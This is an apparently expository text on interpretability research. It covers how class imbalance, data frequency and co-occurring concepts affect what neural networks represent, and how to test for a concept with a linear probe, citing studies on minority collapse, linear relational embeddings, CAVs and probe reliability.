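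How much detail the network loses also depends on the layer. Contrastive methods usually apply the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projector, which is discarded after training. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a hundred ImageNet classes and measured the variance in the projector's output, but fitted their probes to the layers beneath it. With the supervised loss alone, the variance within classes was only 0.014, where the total variance within and between classes can be at most 1. The layers beneath still lost little of the information needed for other datasets. The probes averaged 68.0% on eleven of these, compared with 69.1% for the best mixture of losses and 63.1% for the unsupervised loss alone. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the corresponding figures were 36.1%, 38.5% and 30.4%.

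## Concepts that are rare in the training data

A network may fail to tell albatrosses from mallards if it sees very few of either, even when they have separate labels and no background or other shortcut predicts which is which. Training reduces the average loss over all the examples. If 10 albatrosses and 10 mallards appear among 10,000 images, guessing between the two adds only 20 × log 2 / 10,000 = 0.0014 to that average. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, can add more than this for the weights needed to separate them.

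### Minority collapse

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that beyond a certain imbalance in class sizes, a network stops distinguishing its rare classes from one another altogether. They call this *minority collapse*. Their *layer-peeled model* keeps only the output layer of a network and replaces everything below it with a free vector of activations *h_k,i* for each training example *i* of class *k*. With *C* classes, *n_k* examples in class *k* and *N* examples in total, the problem is to minimise the average cross-entropy loss

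(1/*N*) Σ_*k* Σ_*i* *L*(*W h_k,i*, *y_k*)

subject to two limits on length,

(1/*C*) Σ_*k* ‖*w_k*‖² ≤ *E*_W and (1/*C*) Σ_*k* (1/*n_k*) Σ_*i* ‖*h_k,i*‖² ≤ *E*_H.

Here *y_k* is the label, and *w_k* is the row of *W* that produces the score for class *k*. The limits stand in for weight decay, and they mean that any length used to separate rare classes is unavailable for common ones. When all classes are the same size, the best solution is neural collapse, with the class means at equal angles to one another.

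Fang and colleagues then gave some classes *n*_A examples each and the others only *n*_B, and solved the problem numerically for increasing values of the ratio *R* = *n*_A/*n*_B. The angles between the output weight vectors of the rare classes shrank as *R* rose. At a finite threshold value of *R*, the angles reached zero and the vectors had about the same length, so the model gave all the rare classes equal probabilities on any input. Their theorem covers only the limit as *R* goes to infinity.

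Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the threshold exactly for a version that replaces the limits with penalties, (*λ*_W/2)‖*W*‖² on the output weights and (*λ*_H/2)‖*H*‖² on all the activations together. If *λ* = √(*λ*_W *λ*_H), the rare classes collapse when

*λ* > √*n*_B / *N*.

The threshold follows from comparing how much a small separation lowers the loss with how much it raises the penalties. Suppose albatrosses and mallards are the only two rare classes, with *n*_B examples each, and the network gives them identical scores. To separate them, it can shift the albatrosses' activations by +*a* and the mallards' by −*a* in an unused direction, and shift the two output weights by +*b* and −*b*. Each bird's correct score rises by *ab* and the competing score falls by *ab*, which for small shifts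 lowers the average loss by 2*n*_B*ab*/*N*. The penalties rise by *λ*_W*b*² + *λ*_H*n*_B*a*², which is at least 2*λ*√*n*_B·*ab* for a given product *ab*. The separation therefore lowers the total of loss and penalties only if *n*_B/*N* exceeds *λ*√*n*_B, or *λ* < √*n*_B/*N*. Because the problem has an equivalent convex form, a larger separation can't lower the total if a small one doesn't.

For a fixed penalty, the condition can also be written as a threshold on the imbalance ratio. With *C*_A common classes and *C*_B rare ones, collapse occurs when

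*R* ≥ (1/*C*_A) [1/(*λ*√*n*_B) − *C*_B].

With five common classes and five rare ones with 100 images each, an imbalance ratio of only 3 is enough to cross the threshold when *λ* = 0.005. The threshold rises to about 631 when *λ*_W = 0.001 and *λ*_H = 0.000001, values that Hong and Ling used in some of their experiments. A dataset's imbalance ratio therefore means little unless the strength of the regularisation is also known.

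In this theory, the activations of the rare classes also collapse to a single vector, so no probe could distinguish the classes. Dang, Tran and colleagues extended the analysis to classes of many different sizes in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (2024). They required the activations to be non-negative, as a ReLU makes them, and derived the number of examples below which a class becomes indistinguishable from others. The main limitation of all these results, as of the free-variable proofs of neural collapse, is that they ignore what the images show.

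### Minority collapse in real networks

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. They kept all the training images in three, five or seven classes (5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in Fashion-MNIST) and reduced the number in the others. In both VGG and ResNet networks, the output weights of the rare classes converged on one vector once the imbalance was large enough. For a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the layer-peeled model closely predicted the point of collapse, although Fang and colleagues had to set its length limits from the trained networks. Stronger weight decay made the collapse occur at a lower imbalance ratio.

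Full collapse sometimes required extreme imbalance. With seven common classes, a ResNet-18 collapsed fully at an imbalance ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, which left one or two images in each rare class.

Hong and Ling found collapse at much milder ratios by using stronger penalties. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 images in each of five classes and 100 in each of the other five. The formula gives a threshold of *λ* = √100/3,000 = 0.0033, and the rare classes collapsed at that value. When they fixed *λ* at 0.005 and varied the size of the common classes instead, collapse again began near the predicted ratio of 3. However, they penalised the last layer's activations directly and switched off ordinary weight decay to match the theory. They also found that all ten classes collapsed together at a weaker penalty than the theory predicts, and they describe the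 theory as only a partial explanation of real networks.

Accuracy can fall before the collapse is complete. Fang and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST with six images in each rare class and either six or 6,000 in each common class. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower with 6,000, although the number of rare images was the same. They then tried *oversampling*, which repeats each rare image many times. In the layer-peeled model, ten copies of an image have the same effect as ten different images.

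| Number of common classes | VGG-11, ordinary training | VGG-11, oversampling | ResNet-18, ordinary training | ResNet-18, oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

These are test accuracies on the rare classes at a ratio of 1,000, with the best of four oversampling rates. The best rate was never 1,000, which would have made the classes equally common. Repeating the rare examples restores their classes' weight in the loss, but six pictures of a coat still contain little information about how other coats look.

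None of these results shows that the hidden layers of a real network lose the concept. Fang and colleagues compared output weights, which can coincide while the activations differ, and Hong and Ling compared average predictions. Fang and colleagues report that the rare classes' weights have nearly equal lengths even at an infinite ratio, where the network never sees a rare image. A probe may still find the difference in such a network, as it did for coats and dresses in the Dominoes control. A network with minority collapse may therefore have a concept that is separable but unused. Fitting a probe to its hidden layers on balanced data would test this.

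### Linear relational embeddings

Language models provide more direct evidence about hidden layers. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how often a fact must appear in the training text before a model represents it in a simple linear form. They studied 25 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. Each fact links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (the trumpet) through a relation (plays the instrument).

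When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer holds a vector *s* for the subject, and the last layer ends up with a vector *o* from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. A *linear relational embedding*, or LRE, replaces them with a single linear map for the whole relation,

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

The model's actual computation is *F*(*s*, *c*), where *c* is the rest of the prompt. *W* is the average of the derivative ∂*F*/∂*s* over eight example facts, and *b* is the average of *F*(*s*, *c*) − (∂*F*/∂*s*)*s* over the same facts. This is a first-order Taylor approximation of *F*. Because the average derivative tends to underestimate the slope, Merullo and colleagues also multiply *W* by a constant chosen for each relation. The model doesn't have to answer the eight examples correctly, so they could use the same eight for every model and every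 stage of training.

They judge an LRE mainly by its *causality* score, the share of edits made with the linear map that produce the intended answer. For example, they edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should predict "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens. Another score, *faithfulness*, measures how often the map and the model predict the same word. It can be misleadingly high early in training, when a model gives the same answer to almost everything.

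### Counting how often a fact appears

Merullo and colleagues counted a fact as appearing whenever its subject and object occurred together, which earlier research had found to be a good proxy for a statement of the fact. For two versions of OLMo, an open language model with published training data, they searched the batches of text in training order and counted a pair when both terms appeared in the same sequence. The search covered more than 10,000 terms in about 2 trillion tokens and took roughly a day on 900 processors.

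The counts for GPT-J, an older open model, came from whole documents because no record of its training batches was available. On OLMo, counts from batches and from whole documents agreed closely. The whole-document counts were slightly higher because a model may never see the beginning and end of a long document together.

The logarithm of a relation's average co-occurrence count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score. Above a certain count, the average causality score exceeded 0.9.

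| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed for mean causality above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract lists OLMo-7B before GPT-J but gives their thresholds in the opposite order, so readers could easily match each threshold to the wrong model. The thresholds are not strict minimums, because some rarer relations also have good linear maps.

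The smaller OLMo needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, which suggests that larger models can form a linear map from fewer examples. Size doesn't explain why GPT-J needed fewer than OLMo-7B. The two models trained on different text, and GPT-J's count is, if anything, too high. The table covers only three models, which is too few to establish a general rule for how the threshold changes with size.

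### Why the stage of training hardly matters

Merullo and colleagues also tested the OLMo models at earlier stages of training, beginning after 41 billion tokens, or about 2% of the training text. Relations that had passed the threshold by then were very likely to have good linear maps. A pair must appear about once in every 20 million tokens to reach 1,998 co-occurrences in 41 billion tokens. A pair that appears once in every billion tokens reaches that count only near the end of training.

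The number of relevant examples explains when the maps form better than general capability does, since a model at 2% of its training is much less capable overall than the finished model. Each time a subject and object co-occur, training can strengthen the link from the subject to the object, and the unrelated text in between seems to do little to undo this.

This differs from minority collapse, where adding examples of common classes can make rare classes indistinguishable even if the number of rare examples stays the same. The theory of minority collapse describes the best solution to a penalised loss, which a network approaches only late in training, after many passes through the same data. Large language models usually see most of their text once or a few times and stop training well before that point, so the accumulated number of updates may matter more than a fact's share of the data.

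### Estimating data frequency from a model

If frequent facts have better linear maps, the quality of the maps should help to predict how often terms appeared in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to make this prediction from measurements of LRE quality. For example, the quality of the map from "John Lennon" to "The Beatles" helps to estimate how often those names occurred.

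The estimates were approximate, but much better than estimates based only on the model's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. The regression also worked, without retraining, on a second language model with different training data. It could therefore help identify subjects that the training data covers poorly when a model's weights are public but its data are secret.

### What the frequency thresholds leave open

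The thresholds come from observation, and common relations may differ from rare ones in ways that also affect linearity. In earlier tests of LREs, the linear map worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for fewer than 30% of stars and their constellations. Cities appear in text more often than stars, but also in more varied contexts. Following the same relations through training removes some of these differences, but it doesn't show how adding a thousand sentences about stars would change the result.

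The same difficulty affects research on numbers. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted the integers up to 10,000 in four collections of training text and compared the counts with how nine language models represent numerical size. This can show a relationship, but the models may differ in much more than how often large numbers appeared in their training data.

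An LRE also differs from a test of separability because it describes how a model gets from a subject to an object, whereas a probe tests whether a hyperplane divides trumpeters from other musicians. If the LRE is faithful, the model can separate musicians by instrument, because the scores for "trumpet" and "guitar" are both linear functions of *s*, and so is their difference. But a probe might also separate trumpeters perfectly in a model that gets from the musician to the instrument by a strongly nonlinear route. A fact that appears fewer than 1,998 times may therefore lack a good LRE and still be easy to decode.

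### Changing the frequency directly

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often toxicity (insulting or hateful language) appeared in the training data and used probes to measure the concept's separability. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added text from the forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%, while keeping the amount of C4 text constant. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

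The researchers tested the models on 8,960 short texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head in each model and measured the probe's accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on. Attention heads are the units that combine information from different words. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the model trained with none, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The model with 25% forum text also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

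A smaller experiment suggests a mechanism. When a network has more features to represent than dimensions, their directions must overlap, a situation known as *superposition*. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional activation space on text made from 12 repeating sequences, and treated each sequence as a feature. They measured a feature's entanglement by

*E_i* = max |*v_i · v_j*| over all other features *j*,

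where *v_i* is the feature's direction with length 1. Even the most even arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has an average entanglement of 0.43. In the trained models, common features averaged around 0.8. Rare ones were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as Li and colleagues added more examples of them.

A linear detector that must not respond to the other feature keeps 60% of its signal at an overlap of 0.8, as in the earlier example of birds and backgrounds, but only 31% at 0.95. Rarity can therefore make a concept harder to separate without removing it, because more common features lie in nearly the same direction.

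The improved representation of toxicity also made steering more effective. Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads along the directions the probes had found. Models trained on more forum text wrote more toxic text without steering but less with it, up to a certain proportion of forum text. This suggests that the directions corresponded better to the concept in those models.

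This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across existing facts, but the gain in average accuracy was small for such a large change in the data. The baseline model had also seen some toxic text, because C4's filters let some through. The forum text also increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens and added slang and a conversational style, and any of these changes could have helped the probes. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text to another model's training data would help separate these effects from the effect of how often toxicity appears.

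## Concepts that always appear together

The forum text in Li and colleagues' experiment contained both slang and toxicity. If toxic text always contained slang and other text never did, even a billion more examples with the same pattern would not show whether the label "toxic" refers to toxicity or to slang. A concept can therefore be impossible to isolate even when it is common in the data and has its own label.

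### What the data leave undetermined

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 training images, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

| Training images | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 500 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 500 |

Suppose also that a layer has two units. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for triangles and −1 for squares. All the training images then lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Three possible directions give these scores:

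| Direction *w* | Red triangle | Blue square | Red square | Blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Triangle, (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Their sum, (½, ½) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The training images contain only red triangles and blue squares. Each image gets the same score along all three directions, so the training loss is the same for each direction. The scores differ only on images missing from the data. For example, a red square is classified as red using the red direction and as not red using the triangle direction, while the sum gives no answer. The labels "red" and "triangle" also apply to exactly the same training images, so an analyst who trains a probe for each will get the same direction twice.

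A penalty on large weights breaks the tie without regard to the label's meaning. The squared lengths of the three directions are 1, 1 and ½, so the penalty favours the sum. If the triangle unit took the values ±3 instead, the smallest weights that gave the same training scores would be (0.1, 0.3). A red square would then score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so a probe trained to detect red would classify it as not red.

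The argument also applies to a network's own weights. Without noise, a single red square resolves the ambiguity. If that square must also score +1 for "red", then *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 1 as well as *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both.

### A test for entanglement

A direction found for concept A is entangled with concept B if it also responds to B. Measuring this takes four steps.

1. Train a probe for A.
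2. Collect inputs that agree on A but differ in B, such as red triangles and red squares.
3. Subtract the probe's average output on the inputs without B from its average output on those with B.
4. Divide the result by the change in output when A varies and B stays fixed, because the scale of a probe's output is arbitrary.

For a red probe in the example above, the ratio is 0 if the probe found the red direction and 1 if it found the sum. If it found the triangle direction, its output does not respond to red, so the ratio is infinite.

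*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a related definition, in which a CAV for A is entangled with B if every input with B scores higher along it than every input without B. This definition does not hold A fixed. If all red objects are triangles, a good triangle CAV will give red objects high scores because they are triangles.

They studied entanglement with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". They trained the same small convolutional network on three versions of the data and compared the CAVs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

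| Version of the data | Similarity of the red and triangle CAVs |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| Red objects are always triangles, but triangles can be any colour | Small positive association |
| Red and triangle only occur together | Close to the similarity of either concept with itself |

Concepts that never occur together had the opposite effect. The CAVs for red, blue and green pointed partly away from one another, so the red CAV also meant "not blue" and "not green".

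Entanglement can distort measures of how much a concept matters to a class. The TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced along with the CAV, is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations along the CAV raises the class score. For the class "striped triangles", only the concepts "stripes" and "triangle" should score high. That held in the version with all combinations, but when red objects were always triangles, "red" also scored high.

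Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for red is misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so they think the network is unlikely to be using colour. But perfect accuracy shows only that the network can classify these images without red. Since every red object in that version is a triangle, red is valid evidence for "triangle", and the network may give it some weight. The TCAV score cannot distinguish this possibility from an entangled CAV.

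### When the network merges the concepts

A probe for concept A might respond to concept B for two reasons. The network may encode both concepts along one direction, in which case it needs retraining. It may also encode them separately, but the examples used to fit the probe don't distinguish between them, so the probe needs better examples.

A network might merge two concepts that always occur together because it can then use smaller weights. Suppose an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs two concepts, A and B, each coded as 1 or 0, using the same weights for both steps. Giving each concept its own direction requires a total squared weight of 2. If A and B always occur together, the autoencoder can instead give both a weight of 1/√2 on a single unit. Each concept then contributes ½ to its own reconstruction and ½ to the other's, so both are reconstructed as 1, with a total squared weight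 of 1. Weight decay favours this solution. However, when A appears alone, the autoencoder reconstructs both A and B as ½.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this kind of sharing in autoencoders trained on lists of which common words appear in a passage. For example, the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Related words clustered when the autoencoder had to compress 10,000 words into 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the arrangement of features depends on the training objective as well as the data, so a classifier may behave differently from these autoencoders, which had to reconstruct their inputs.

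Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, provide evidence from *concept bottleneck models*, image networks that predict a set of labelled concepts and then predict the class from those. They trained only the part that predicts concepts, a ResNet-18, on computer-generated scenes containing two to four shapes. They correlated one pair of shapes in each dataset and tested the network on scenes without the correlation.

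One pair was a torus and an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). As the correlation rose, accuracy on the torus stayed high, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy fell on at least one shape in every pair.

| Pair that always occurred together | Accuracy on the pair | Other shapes below 90% |
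|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% and 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% and 100.0% | Cylinder, 77.2% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% and 78.4% | None |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% and 77.5% | None |

The icosphere's 43.1% suggests that the network had learned to report an icosphere whenever it detected a torus, a rule that would be right about half the time. In other pairs, the network learned both shapes poorly. An ordinary test set would not reveal these failures because it has the same correlations as the training data.

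These accuracies measure the network's outputs, so the hidden layers might still encode the icosphere. But the errors on cylinders suggest that features were missing. In the second row of the table, cylinders were not correlated with cubes or tori, so the output weights for "cylinder" had suitable examples to learn from. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share features, and that the network failed to develop these features when it could predict cubes from tori. Training a separate network for each shape raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 points but hardly changed accuracy on cubes.

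When the two shapes appeared together often but not always, giving more weight to the examples with only one of them reduced the problem. At a correlation of 0.94, Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on these examples by 14, and accuracy on the icosphere rose from 71.9% to 80.6%. At 0.88, multiplying the loss by 12 raised accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0%.

### When the examples confuse the probe

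A probe can be entangled even if the layer separates the concepts perfectly. Suppose one unit encodes only A and another only B, both as ±1 plus independent noise with standard deviations *σ*_A and *σ*_B. Each concept is present in half the examples, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. The least-squares probe for A then has a ratio of B's effect to A's effect of

*ρσ*_A² / (1 − *ρ*² + *σ*_B²).

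Because A's unit is noisy, B provides useful additional evidence about A. With *σ*_A = 1 and *σ*_B = 0.5, the ratio rises steeply with the correlation.

| Correlation between A and B in the probe's examples | Effect of B on the probe for A, relative to A's own effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 |

More examples with the same correlation would not change these values. The probe can also be highly accurate on similar data, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that CAVs with high accuracy often relied heavily on correlated features.

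The choice of comparison images can have a similar effect. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for. When the comparison images were labelled by experts as lacking the feature, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, its opposite. The two CAVs used the same comparison images. The pattern disappeared when random comparison images were used with the same network. Many of these CAVs were not much more accurate than chance, so the example is better evidence of the effect of the images than of what the network represents.

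Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and fed them to two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then made two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the data used to find directions. Because the models never changed, any loss of separation had to come from those data or from the method for finding directions.

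One study compared linear probes with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. For each concept, it measured how well the probe's output or the best-matching autoencoder feature correlated with the true labels on separate test sentences. The probes' scores stayed consistent up to a correlation of 0.5 between the concepts and fell beyond that. The probes generally outperformed the autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9.

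Mueller and colleagues also tested each probe on the other concepts. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. The models therefore encoded the concepts separately, and the deterioration at high correlations came from the examples.

Directions that separate concepts well may still be poor tools for changing one concept at a time. Mueller and colleagues increased the feature that best matched each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts in the model's last layer. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the three kinds of autoencoder they report, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. This happened even when the correlation in the autoencoder's training data was only 0.1. So concepts can affect one another in later layers without having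 occurred together in the examples, and a steering experiment can't replace the entanglement test.

### Using examples with one concept alone

If the analyst has examples of all four combinations, they can refit the probe with equal weight on each and repeat the test. If the probe no longer responds to B, the original examples caused the response. If it still does, the network's directions for the two concepts overlap.

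Overall accuracy on balanced data is not enough to show whether a layer represents A and B separately. Suppose the layer has merged them into a single unit that contains their sum. A probe for A can still classify three of the four combinations correctly, which gives 75% accuracy. Only comparing inputs with A alone to inputs with B alone reveals that the layer represents both in the same way.

Examples with A alone can help show whether a layer represents A and B separately, even if B never occurs without A. Let *m*₀, *m*_A and *m*_AB be the average activations for inputs with neither concept, A alone and both. Adding A shifts the average by *m*_A − *m*₀, and adding B shifts it by *m*_AB − *m*_A. In the two-unit layer from the start of this section, the shifts are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are perpendicular. In a layer that contains only the sum, the three averages are −2, 0 and 2, so both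 shifts are 2 and no direction can respond to one concept without the other. The version of Elements in which only triangles can be red would allow this comparison, because it contains blue squares, blue triangles and red triangles.

The comparison assumes that B causes the same shift whether or not A is present. It also needs enough examples with A alone. Any error in *m*_A lengthens one shift and shortens the other, which makes the shifts look less alike than they are and can hide a merged representation. To avoid this, the analyst can split the examples with A alone in half and use a different half to calculate each shift.

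### When no such examples exist

Real datasets often lack examples of one concept without the other. Heidemann and colleagues wanted to compare accuracy on images with exactly one of two concepts against accuracy on the rest, but in a collection of 50,000 German traffic signs, they could do this for only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts. For example, an octagonal sign always carries the word "stop".

Similar CAVs are no evidence that a network has merged two concepts if no example shows one concept without the other. For the version of Elements where red and triangle only occur together, Nicolson and colleagues chose the images for their CAVs from combinations in the dataset. The images for "red" and for "triangle" therefore all showed red triangles, and the two CAVs would have been nearly identical however the network encoded colour and shape.

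Forcing the two directions to be perpendicular does not solve the problem either. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes overlap when fitting CAVs for concepts such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of celebrities. The CAVs became almost perpendicular with little loss of AUC, but these concepts sometimes occur apart. If a dataset contains only red triangles and blue squares, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and both classify every image correctly, yet nothing in the data determines which direction represents red and which represents triangle.

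The most direct solution is to create the missing inputs. A network trained without red squares can still process one, and an analyst can measure its activations, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the Dominoes networks trained at 100% correlation. In photographs, an analyst can erase a concept. Heidemann and colleagues removed a bird's bill, and their model still predicted the bill's colour and shape with high confidence.

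Edited images can be hard to interpret because they may look unlike anything in the training data. Heidemann and colleagues compared how well a model had learned the digits 1 and 2 on traffic signs. Its accuracy on signs with only one of the digits suggested that it had learned 1 properly and 2 less well. But erasing the 2 changed both predictions, while erasing the 1 hardly changed either. They suspect that the model also relied on other correlated features.

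If creating new inputs is impossible, separating the concepts requires an assumption from outside the data. One type of sparse autoencoder that Mueller and colleagues tested learns from the differences between paired sentences and assumes that only a few concepts change within each pair. Its score held up even at a correlation of 1. Without such an assumption, an analyst can claim only to have found a direction for "red triangle", which will predict either label correctly as long as the two concepts keep occurring together.

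## Testing for a concept with a linear probe

A linear probe can measure how well a layer separates the concept when examples exist for every combination of concept and shortcut. The probe's score also depends on how the analyst chooses the examples, splits them and fits the probe. The procedure below guards against high scores that come from these choices. The numbers are for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

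1. Choose the layers before looking at any scores. The last hidden layer matters most because the output layer receives nothing else, and a few earlier layers help to locate where a concept disappears. Choosing in advance removes the false positive of one lucky layer among many.
2. Collect group-balanced examples that the network did not train on. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on each background. Adding 642 randomly chosen landbirds on each background gives 2,568 images. Balance removes the false positive in which the probe predicts the bird from the background. New images remove another, since a network may separate a few exceptions only because it has memorised them.
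3. Split the examples in half so that no source or template appears in both halves. If one cut-out bird appears on two backgrounds, both pictures belong in the same half, and so do all sentences built from one template. Otherwise, a probe can score well by recognising a particular bird or phrase.
4. Fit a regularised probe. Scale all activations to the same variance, fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and choose the penalty by cross-validation within the training half. With only 1,284 images for 2,048 activations, a probe without a penalty could fit almost any labels. The penalty limits this overfitting, and scoring the probe only on the other half stops it from passing as evidence.
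5. Report worst-group accuracy with a confidence interval. The worst group reveals a probe that does well on average but fails on one combination, and the interval guards against treating a chance difference as real.
6. Fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network of the same architecture and to a network trained on unbiased data.

With 321 held-out images in each group, a group accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. With 56 images, the size of the smallest training group, the interval would be 82% to 98%. The lowest of four group scores also tends to understate the true accuracy. If a probe's true accuracy is 90% on every group, its lowest score will average about 88%. Comparisons between two networks should therefore use the same images. The bootstrap, which resamples those images many times and recomputes both scores each time, gives an interval for the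 difference.

### The two reference networks

Running the same probe on an untrained network guards against a false positive, because random weights can already preserve a concept, as they preserved colour in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. If the probe scores as high on the untrained network as on the trained one, the score is no evidence that training developed the concept.

Comparing probes on a trained and an untrained network is fair only if the penalty on the probe's weights is chosen separately for each network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) probes DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. Each probe's score is *R*², the share of a property's variance that it predicts. With one fixed penalty, *R*² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33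 for an untrained copy. When cross-validation chose the penalties, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The fixed penalty therefore made the gain from training look more than twice as large, 0.55 instead of 0.25. The untrained network's activations varied much less, so its probe needed larger weights, which the fixed penalty suppressed.

Training does not always raise the score. In the same scenes, an untrained ResNet-50 reached 0.95 and a pretrained one reached 0.93. However, Kutluozen and colleagues exclude this network from their totals because of how its untrained version normalises activations.

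Comparing the biased network with one trained on unbiased data guards against another false positive, which is taking a fairly high score to mean that the concept is fully represented. Suppose a probe reaches 85% on the biased network, 65% on the untrained one and 97% on the unbiased one. Biased training then added 20 points to the untrained network's score, compared with 32 for unbiased training. The two trained networks need the same architecture, starting weights, training settings and number of images. Otherwise the gap between their scores may partly reflect something other than bias, such as the shortage of data that Kirichenko and colleagues suspected when they trained on Waterbirds from scratch.

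If the network started from pretrained weights, the analyst should also probe those weights before the biased training, because ImageNet pretraining alone accounted for most of the Waterbirds score in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

### When the probe reads only the background

If an analyst scores the probe on images in the training proportions instead of a balanced set, a layer that encodes the background but nothing about birds can pass the test. The background rule from the first section correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images.

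| How the analyst scores the background-only probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training split | 95.0% |
| Average of the accuracies on waterbirds and landbirds | 95.0% |
| AUC on the training split | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on group-balanced images | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% |

Weighting the two bird types equally does not reveal that the probe relies on the background, because the background matches the bird type in 95% of the images of each type. This reliance shows only when accuracy is compared across all four combinations of bird type and background.

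### Correlated features when the concept is enough

Balancing the groups would solve the problem if a probe used correlated features only when they made it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use them even when the concept alone gives perfect accuracy. They chose assumptions that favour the probe:

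- The layer is frozen, and it keeps the concept apart from everything else. Some units respond only to the concept and the others only to other features.
- The concept's units alone separate all the probe's training examples.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe, the other features also separate the labels.

They also assume that the activations are centred on zero and that the probe puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this boundary on separable data if it trains for long enough. Under these assumptions, the probe always gives some weight to the other features.

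The linear probe that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary does not use the concept alone. Turning the weight vector of the best concept-only probe by a small angle *θ* towards the other features multiplies the concept's contribution by cos *θ*, a loss of about *θ*²/2. The other features add an amount proportional to *θ*, which is larger than the loss when *θ* is small enough. The nearest examples therefore move further from the boundary. The remaining examples were already further away, so a small enough turn keeps them beyond the old minimum distance.

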